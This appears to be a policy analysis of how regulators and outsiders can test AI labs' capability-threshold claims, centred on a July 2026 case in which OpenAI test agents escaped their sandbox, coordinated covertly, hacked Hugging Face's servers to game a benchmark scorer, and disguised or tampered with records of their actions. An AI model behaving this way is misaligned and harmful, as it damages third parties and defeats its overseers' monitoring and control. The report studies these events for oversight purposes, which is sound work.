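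According to the card, OpenAI protected Astra internally by encrypting its checkpoints and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent. But OpenAI's account of internal deployment doesn't include the date staff first used Astra or how many did. Without the date, an outsider can't tell whether staff were using a Critical model before these safeguards were in place.

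Anthropic has shown that a company can publish more about models it hasn't released. It published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview, although it gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how it covers unreleased models and how the company reviews models before using them internally, and it refers to one model only as "Model 2". A code name lets a company report a risk without announcing a product, though outsiders may struggle to connect the report with a model they can later test.

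Outsiders may not learn about a model until long after it is in use or under test. METR evaluated a snapshot of Mythos 5.2, wrote down its observations on 23 September 2026, and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. If a company keeps a model to itself indefinitely, information about it may never be published unless a law or a policy like Anthropic's requires a report.

### What outside evaluators get

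Some evaluators work with a model before its release. The table shows the terms for several evaluations in 2026. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

| Evaluator and model | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Model access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview | 10 business days |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | Model access, used for five test tasks | 10 business days |
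| METR, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Access to an early snapshot, a questionnaire and a researcher interview | Not given |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Four tests relevant to monitoring, none of which had the model act as an agent | "Limited" |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | A pre-release checkpoint, a version trained not to refuse and two versions with safeguards | Not given |

Ten business days is enough to run benchmarks, but not to run a laboratory trial with novices or to build new tests if the old ones are too easy. METR's tests were too easy for Mythos 5 in June, and METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks.

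Short evaluations also depend heavily on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models and trends, and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic then correctly wrote in the system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. Because those findings relied partly on Anthropic's information, they can't fully confirm that assessment.

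Three weeks later, Anthropic made a similar statement about Opus 5.5, writing that its measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) had looked for evidence of a dramatic acceleration of research, but warned that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". A reader of Anthropic's summary could easily think that METR had checked the threshold. When METR later got extensive internal data, it estimated a roughly twofold speed-up.

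METR does this pre-release work without pay, which removes one conflict of interest. It drafts the summary, Anthropic can review and edit it, and METR signs off on the final version. Developers need a chance to correct errors and remove secrets. But readers see only the final text, so they can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a typo or softened a conclusion. METR could remedy this simply by publishing a list of the substantive changes.

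Evaluators can sometimes disagree in public, as METR did over Anthropic's August report. They can also state the limits of their work. AISI said in Astra's card that it had been unable to complete its agentic tests of how well people could monitor the model, and that it was making no overall claim about this. It also reported that up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. A bare statement that AISI had tested Astra would have left out these useful warnings.

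Deeper access can change what evaluators find. In its October 2026 review at OpenAI, METR found gaps in monitoring that were not visible from outside. Such access requires staff time, some form of security clearance and the developer's consent. The companies most willing to grant it may also have the least to hide, so we can't infer much from good results in these reviews about companies that refuse.

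SecureBio's work on Astra shows why access to several versions is useful. SecureBio measured a score of 57.8% on the virology test, excluding refused questions. OpenAI's own results on what appears to be the same test imply an equivalent figure of about 60%. The gap could come from a different checkpoint or different settings. Both figures are far above the mark, so the gap doesn't matter here, but two points could decide a close case, and an outsider would then need to know exactly which version each group had tested.

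### What comparative scoring finds

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. No other company scored above a D+.

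Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. The other five companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D or D−. These grades don't measure how completely the companies report dangerous-capability tests. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary commitments, including whether a company supported a statement on superintelligence and took part in the institute's own survey. Others concern system prompts, incident reports and lobbying.

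The risk assessment grades are more relevant here. They cover dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, trials with human users, outside review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding security flaws. The top three companies each received a C+, lower than their grades for information sharing, and four others received an F. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on AI research. They also found no procedure that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

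The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they have the four lowest overall scores. They may have worse safety practices, or the experts may have had less evidence in their favour, and probably both are true. The index is good evidence of which companies disclose little, but it is no evidence that any particular determination was wrong, because a company's overall grade doesn't show whether a given model was dangerous or whether the company misjudged it.

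A more useful index for this purpose would count, for each threshold determination, how many of the seven items in the first table the developer had published, given to a third party or withheld. Graders could then measure disclosure without having to judge how safe the company was. A company could still score well by publishing complete results from weak tests, but outsiders could then see that the tests were weak.

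### Employees and leaks

Employees can provide evidence that developers leave out of system cards, such as an earlier pass mark or a message from a researcher who disagreed with the determination. Some have permission, as when Anthropic let METR interview a member of its AI R&D Intel team. An employee who thinks the company has broken its framework may have to act without permission, and risks losing their job.

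California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They don't have to prove a breach, which matters because one person will rarely have seen all the evidence. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

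SB 53's special whistleblower protections don't cover everyone who might have relevant information. An engineer who runs the computers used for testing may see the results but not be covered, because the job doesn't include assessing risk. California's general whistleblower law may still protect the engineer's report to the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or watchdog groups among those to whom employees can safely report. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's existing whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act.

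A company's conduct can undermine a good whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing, more than it asked about outside testing or internal use of models. Its reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the signer from criticising the company.

If nobody comes forward, that is some evidence that no breach occurred, but how much depends on how many people would know. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance of a breach, that 20 employees would know about it, and that each would independently have a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Silence then lowers the probability of a breach to

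(0.3 × 0.36) / (0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7) ≈ 13%.

If just five people would know, silence lowers the probability only to about 25%. These numbers are invented, and colleagues' decisions are not independent, since people may be encouraged by a colleague's report or deterred by a colleague's firing. But companies have good security reasons to limit who knows about their most dangerous models, and those limits also make silence less reassuring.

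A leak can also mislead, because someone angry with the company may pass on the one message describing a model as dangerous and leave out the later tests that showed otherwise. The company may be unable to answer without releasing material it has good reason to protect. An accuser therefore needs more than a damaging quotation, ideally a full test log that others can authenticate.

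## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's Critical threshold

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted this, published a long technical report and let outside researchers read the models' reasoning. This evidence still did not settle whether the main model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

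The test was ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own task, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the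 next day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 5% of the agents involved ran GPT-5.6 Sol and about 95% ran an unreleased research model. OpenAI (2026) first described the unreleased model as "even more capable" than Sol, and a week later as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The prototype was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

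An accuser has unusually strong evidence for most of the case. OpenAI has published a timeline accurate to the minute, and the framework was public. OpenAI also concedes that its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests, and that its newer monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The hard part is proving that the prototype's capabilities were Critical rather than only High.

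### Two ways to reach Critical

OpenAI said when it announced its finding about Astra that meeting either of the two conditions for Critical is enough. The first is about exploiting unknown flaws, and the second is about whole attacks. The table splits both conditions into their clauses. "Not met" means that the agents did not do what the clause describes in July, which doesn't show that they couldn't.

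| Clause | Public facts about the intrusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both: a "model" has the ability | About 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack, but one prototype agent carried out the main chain of the break-in | Undetermined |
| Both: the targets are "hardened" | OpenAI wrote that agents attacked "hardened production environments", but has no written standard for the word | Met, on OpenAI's description |
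| First: finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks | Agents did this against software on OpenAI's own network and against Hugging Face's servers | Met |
| First: "of all severity levels" | OpenAI's report contains no severity ratings | Undetermined |
| First: in "many" systems | The new flaws were mainly in one package server and in Hugging Face's platform | Not met |
| First: in "real-world critical systems" | The systems were real, but Hugging Face is not a bank, a hospital or a power grid | Undetermined |
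| First: "without human intervention" | No human directed the attack, and OpenAI learned of it about a week later | Met |
| Second: devises and executes an attack "end-to-end" | Agents got from an isolated test environment to private data and administrator access | Met |
| Second: uses "novel strategies" | OpenAI knew of no earlier unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, but some of the methods were familiar | Undetermined |
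| Second: has only a "high level desired goal" | No human gave the agents Hugging Face as a target or a plan for attacking it | Met |

The intrusion does not show that the first condition was met, because two main targets are not "many" on any ordinary reading. The facts come much closer to meeting the second condition, which sets no requirement for the number of systems or the severity of the flaws.

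Novelty is one of the threshold's two open clauses. In the technical report, OpenAI called the intrusion the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which supports treating the attack as a whole as novel. But OpenAI also wrote that such collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", which counts against novelty if every method has to be new. Looking at the whole attack fits the threshold better, because the clause is about strategies, which can be new even if they combine old methods. The agents also improvised a way of controlling the machines they had hacked, and OpenAI's framework lists new ways of doing that as an example of novelty.

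The clause about the goal is easier to assess. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was told to attack a particular program using only a particular flaw. These detailed instructions concerned a different target, so they gave the agents little help against Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its wording encouraged the agents to look beyond their assigned targets, though it could hardly have contained a plan for breaking into a company that nobody had meant them to attack.

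### The critics' case

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like" the prototype had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model met the threshold on "a plain reading", since it had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the intrusion did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

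Wildeford's point is the hardest to answer because it holds even if the prototype was below the threshold. A company that rates such a model below Critical should be able to say which clause of the threshold's definition the model did not meet. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

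Johnston conceded that it was unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face met the threshold, which mentions exploits "of all severity levels". An accuser might have to show something more severe, such as an attack on the kernel, the core of an operating system. The technical report, published a month later, partly supports his doubt. It describes a kernel attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but that attack used a flaw that was already public, so it was not a zero-day (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker).

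However, the words about severity appear only in the first condition. An accuser who relies on the second can accept Johnston's concession and still argue that the prototype was Critical.

Johnston also made an argument that does not depend on the Critical threshold. In February OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment because it lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston said the model behind the July attack clearly had such autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI would find it very hard to repeat its February answer for any model that it rated High, as it did Sol, and that had worked independently for days.

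OpenAI could still answer that the duty covers only "large-scale internal deployment", since the company says that only a small number of its staff used the prototype. But Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, across several models. That is certainly large-scale, so the dispute would be about whether running a test counts as deployment. This claim may be easier to prove than one about the Critical threshold, at least for Sol, because OpenAI has already accepted the rating it depends on.

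### What "hardened" meant in July and in August

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, the day after the agents reached the internet. In it, OpenAI stated that Sol and Terra had failed in testing to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI listed one test, VulnLMP, under the Critical threshold. In this test, the model looks for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and tries to turn them into working attacks. The model has a very large computing budget and supporting software that can pursue many lines of investigation at once.

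Sol kept up this research for days. In its best runs it found credible flaws and gained some control over the software, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judgement, because it struggled to decide which leads deserved more effort and to turn crashes into something an attacker could use. The company therefore treated the results as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical.

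VulnLMP is a good test of the first condition but much less informative about the second. It involves searching a browser's source code for flaws, whereas someone attacking a company's live network has to find a way in, move between machines and cope with defenders. OpenAI wrote in its July disclosure that the intrusion showed models could find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. The GPT-5.6 card lists ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking when they broke out, only as "informational", with no mark for High or Critical.

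On 26 August OpenAI wrote in the technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This does not flatly contradict the July card, which covered Sol and Terra but not the prototype that did most of the damage. Sol played a small part in the intrusion. One Sol agent reproduced another agent's attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server, then tried and failed to get broader access.

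An accuser could still use the August sentence as an admission. OpenAI could reply that the sentence comes from security advice to other organisations, and that whoever wrote it was not applying the framework. That reply would be more convincing if OpenAI had a different standard for "hardened". The closest it has come to one is conceding that its Cyber Range networks are not hardened, because they lack defences and monitoring. Hugging Face had both, and its security team detected and stopped the intrusion. By that standard, Hugging Face was a hardened target, although it had serious weaknesses.

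### The defences open to OpenAI

In its main accounts of the incident, OpenAI did not argue that the intrusion fell short of Critical. In its defence, it said that the main model was an internal prototype and that the models were running without the safeguards it uses in its products. It also reported, as facts about the attack rather than as a defence, that the agents had used exposed credentials and pooled their work. OpenAI could still argue that either of these facts puts the prototype below the threshold.

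OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype. This matters a great deal if the prototype reached only the High threshold, but it is no defence if the prototype reached Critical, because OpenAI promises safeguards at that level "irrespective of deployment plans".

OpenAI said in September that tests it ran afterwards indicated that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about customers' use of its products. But OpenAI removes these safeguards in capability tests to see what a model can do, so their absence does not weaken the evidence of capability, and it also helps an accuser with the last part of the case.

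**Exposed credentials.** The agents found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face user accounts in a public dataset. These credentials let them upload files as ordinary users, but they had to find and exploit unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face's servers. This weakens the argument that a company isn't a hardened target if an attacker can log in with a leaked password. Human attackers also often use leaked passwords, and neither condition of the threshold excludes attacks that do. The credentials make the attack somewhat less impressive, but they don't account for most of what the agents did.

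Pooled work is the best of the four defences, because the threshold is about what a model can do and hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI wrote in its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that sharing discoveries had amplified the agents' abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that an attack needs five discoveries and that each agent has a 5% chance of making any one of them. The chance that a single agent makes all five is

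0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one in 3 million. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still only about 0.02%. But if they share everything they find, the group needs just one agent to make each discovery, and the chance of success is

(1 − 0.95⁷⁰⁰)⁵ ≈ 1.

With these invented figures, the group almost always succeeds and a lone agent almost never does, so the group's success would be very weak evidence of what one agent can do.

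The real case is less favourable to OpenAI. The company attributed the main chain of the Hugging Face break-in to one instance of the prototype, though that agent could draw on what others had posted. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But their examples mostly involved fooling ExploitGym's scorer, such as by tampering with records of the agents' own actions, and were not steps in the attack on Hugging Face.

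It is also unclear whether "a model" should mean a single copy. An attacker with enough money could run hundreds of copies of a model and let them exchange messages. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among agents, and it tested Sol for Critical with software that pursued many lines of investigation in parallel. It would be odd to count parallel work when a model falls short of Critical in testing but exclude it when a model breaks into another company. Pooling therefore leaves the first row of the table undetermined, but it is a weak reason to conclude that the prototype was below Critical.

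### What METR and Redwood examined

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the intrusion without payment from OpenAI. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice to look at more data. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their private reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

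This is far more than outsiders usually get, but it did not extend to the threshold. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour.

All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered. The performance of the safeguards is the last part of an accuser's case, and the extent of the compromise is much of the evidence for the first part.

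The investigators also could not run the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it. The investigators could study what the model had done over several days in July, but they could not test the defence about pooled work in the natural way, by giving a single agent a new target and seeing how far it got.

The investigators acknowledged further limits to their findings. They could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied heavily on Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They warned that Sol made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed some details of how it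 had trained and used the prototype. The investigators said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

These limits matter more for judging the agents' motives than for judging whether the threshold was crossed. The two reports agree about what happened on most of the clauses in the table. Outsiders mainly lack a controlled test of the prototype and a decision by OpenAI about what the evidence means.

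### Whether OpenAI rated the prototype

OpenAI led people to expect such a decision. On 28 July it promised that, after completing its review of the incident, it would go over the matter with its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework". In the technical report it wrote that its safety governance processes had covered the investigation and the fixes, and it described the advisory group's job of assessing model capabilities. But OpenAI did not give a capability level for the prototype in either the report or the companion post.

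The statements closest to a rating of the prototype are about other models. On 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it wrote that "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" had been assessed at High. The prototype was an earlier model than Astra, so "previous models" may include it. But the phrase could equally refer only to models that OpenAI had released or prepared for release, since those are the models it normally publishes assessments for. If the phrase does include the prototype, OpenAI had rated the prototype High almost three weeks before it published its report on the incident, and did not say what evidence it had used.

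OpenAI's September statements about Astra differ in what they imply about whether the prototype was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". This implies that OpenAI had never found the prototype to be Critical, but leaves open whether it was. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "our first model to reach the Critical level". Taken literally, this means that the prototype had not reached it. Fortune (2026) reported a third version, in which Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release. That version would allow for an unreleased model at the same level.

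In its launch announcement, OpenAI may have meant only that Astra was the first model to get the label, so it would be a mistake to treat the wording as a threshold determination. If OpenAI meant that the prototype fell short of the threshold, it has given readers no test result or argument to check. The company was measuring the prototype's hacking ability when the intrusion happened, so it must have had some scores.

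The same question applies to a third model. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI said this model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. That is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the technical report does not give a capability level for this model either.

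### Whether the shutdown met the duty to halt

After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped work on the prototype, as its promise to "halt further development" would have required if the model was Critical. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had missed.

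Whether this was soon enough depends on what starts the duty. The table counts the days from several possible starting points to 25 July.

| What starts the duty | Date | Days until 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, including some running the prototype, take over a server on OpenAI's network using an unknown flaw | 26 June | 29 |
| Agents first run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 14 |
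| OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 20 July | 5 |
| OpenAI formally finds that the prototype is Critical | No published finding | The duty never starts |

If the duty depends on the model's actual ability, OpenAI was late, because the prototype must already have had that ability when it used it. OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

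If the duty starts when OpenAI has good reason to suspect that a model is Critical, the company's response looks much better. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, before it knew about the connection to Hugging Face, and five days is a short time to find and shut down every copy of a model. If the duty starts only with a formal finding, OpenAI did more than its framework required.

OpenAI also slowed work on other models. It paused some training for two weeks, and in August it reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August under new security requirements. OpenAI presented these measures as a response to the intrusion and to the evidence about Astra. They do not show that it thought the prototype was Critical, since any sensible company would stop using a model that had just broken into someone else's servers, whether or not it was Critical.

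Shutting down the prototype probably satisfied the duty to halt from 25 July onwards, except for the version found four days later, but it could not make up for inadequate safeguards before then. It also put the model out of reach of anyone who might have tested it. However, OpenAI kept the prototype's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in restricted storage, so it could still put the model through the kind of expert trials it later gave Astra and publish the result.

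## What regulators, courts and auditors can establish

A court could find that OpenAI handled the July prototype badly without establishing whether the model was Critical. A judge, regulator or auditor can ask whether a threshold determination was true, whether it was reasonable given the evidence the developer held, and whether the developer reported it honestly. Only the first question depends on what the model can do. The table applies all three questions to Anthropic's August statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two.

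| What the adjudicator asks | What would settle it | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Was it true? | A reliable measurement of the speed-up | Unresolved, since METR's later estimate was roughly two |
| Was it reasonable? | The data and opinions Anthropic had in August | Probably, as a best estimate, since its central figure was just below two |
| Was it honestly reported? | A comparison of the public statement with the private report | Debatable, since Anthropic privately thought a figure above two was plausible |

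METR could criticise Anthropic's wording without knowing the true figure, because it had read both versions.

A determination can also be true by luck. Suppose a framework requires safeguards unless the chance that a model is dangerous is below 5%, and the developer's own evidence puts that chance at 30%. If the developer releases the model without safeguards, an adjudicator who asked only whether the model was in fact dangerous would clear the developer in 70% of such cases, even though the developer took the same unjustified risk in all of them.

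Reasonableness is easy to judge in this example because the framework contains a number, but most frameworks don't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a threshold determination as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an adjudicator might have to ask whether any competent committee could have reached the same conclusion. A developer could still fail this lenient standard, for example by ignoring its own test results or by changing a pass mark after seeing the scores, and dated records would show either.

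### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews both before deploying a model or using one extensively inside the company. The law sets no thresholds of its own. It makes the developer's commitments legally binding, so the legal duty is vague wherever those commitments are vague.

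Developers also may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers may not make them about compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was ...". Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believed a careless claim is not protected.

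The exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework can't use it to excuse the breach, even if it acted sincerely. It may not need an excuse, though, if the framework makes safeguards depend on the developer's own finding. An accuser who relies on the ban on misleading statements may not have to prove that the model crossed a threshold. If a company announces that its model is below a threshold but omits that its own testers could not rule out a crossing, the announcement may be misleading even if it is true.

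SB 53's operative text has no general duty to be careful, so a court can judge a developer's care mainly through the framework the developer wrote and what it has said about that framework. Supporters sometimes describe the law as broader. Brookings, a think tank, argued for example that it creates a "duty of care" against which judges and officials could measure a developer's conduct. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mention due care, but as something that collective safety will partly depend on.

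With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part, which it may do in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It does not have to commission an outside audit.

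Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so a future investigator will be able to request it. But the duty to keep information covers only material removed from a required document, so it doesn't oblige anyone to keep test logs or internal messages that were never going to be published.

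Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can publish an accusation but can't take it to court under the law. The sum is also small, since a company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns that much about every 13 minutes. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

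### Which OpenAI document counts

Press accounts differ on which of OpenAI's frameworks is binding, mostly because they describe different periods. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex as a breach of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI disputed what that text meant. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the Californian law, SB 53. Since then, SB 53 has required OpenAI to follow the newer document. For the five months before that, the Preparedness Framework seems the most likely to have been binding.

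OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If it told the public that it was following that framework when it was not, it could violate the legal ban on misleading statements, whichever document is the official one. An accuser could also argue that parts of the framework still bind OpenAI, because the newer document refers readers to one of the framework's appendices for details of how the company governs deployment. That argument is weaker, because OpenAI plainly designated a single document.

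The Midas Project's September accusation is based on OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three risk tiers for each of several dangers, including loss of control. Forlini reported that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. The omission hardly matters for hacking, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under its Preparedness Framework and the wording of Tier 3 is almost the same. But the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category for loss of control.

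A judge could decide this claim by reading a few documents, without either side having to establish what any of the models could do. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, and OpenAI wrote in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. OpenAI could reply that the alignment tests in its system cards are that summary. It could add that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that it described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

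It is less clear how far SB 53 applies to the July intrusion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considered this a mistake. One reason it may not apply is that companies generally have to report a loss of control only once it leads to harm. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they then have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI also limited its framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get round oversight.

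But SB 53 requires frameworks to describe how developers manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". So an investigator could ask OpenAI for its assessment of the prototype's internal use and for the summary it sent to the state. If OpenAI never made an assessment, that would be easy to establish, and the dispute would be about whether its framework required one.

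In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could burden smaller competitors but might be necessary. A monitoring duty would create dated records of what unreleased models did, which outsiders lack.

### The European Union and New York

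The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power to find out whether a determination was true. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

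The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's requirements. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025 and that the Act goes fully into effect in August 2027. That date is the deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025. The duties for newer models applied from the start, and the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models.

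Signatories must give the AI Office their full framework without redactions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is only the public summary of the document it uses to meet this requirement, so European officials may be able to read promises that the public cannot. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is its main weakness for a case like the July intrusion. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers a prototype it never intended to release.

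New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act, which was due at its signing to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers could not have broken it in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Californian model as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, the state will depend heavily on the information companies provide.

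### What the states have demanded from OpenAI

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They said that OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, and that its products may pose an imminent risk of irreparable harm. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

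The list in the letter covers most of what an accuser would want, although the letter doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework or any capability threshold. The list includes everything related to the prototype, every use of ExploitGym, and any staff concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. The attorneys general warned that a court could punish OpenAI for failing to preserve this material if a lawsuit followed.

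They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way. The request is understandable, because a test had ended with a break-in at another company. But OpenAI also uses such tests to find out whether a model is Critical. Later that month, it used one kind of these tests, under closer supervision, to establish that Astra could break into a browser. A long halt would have left the company and any future investigator with less evidence.

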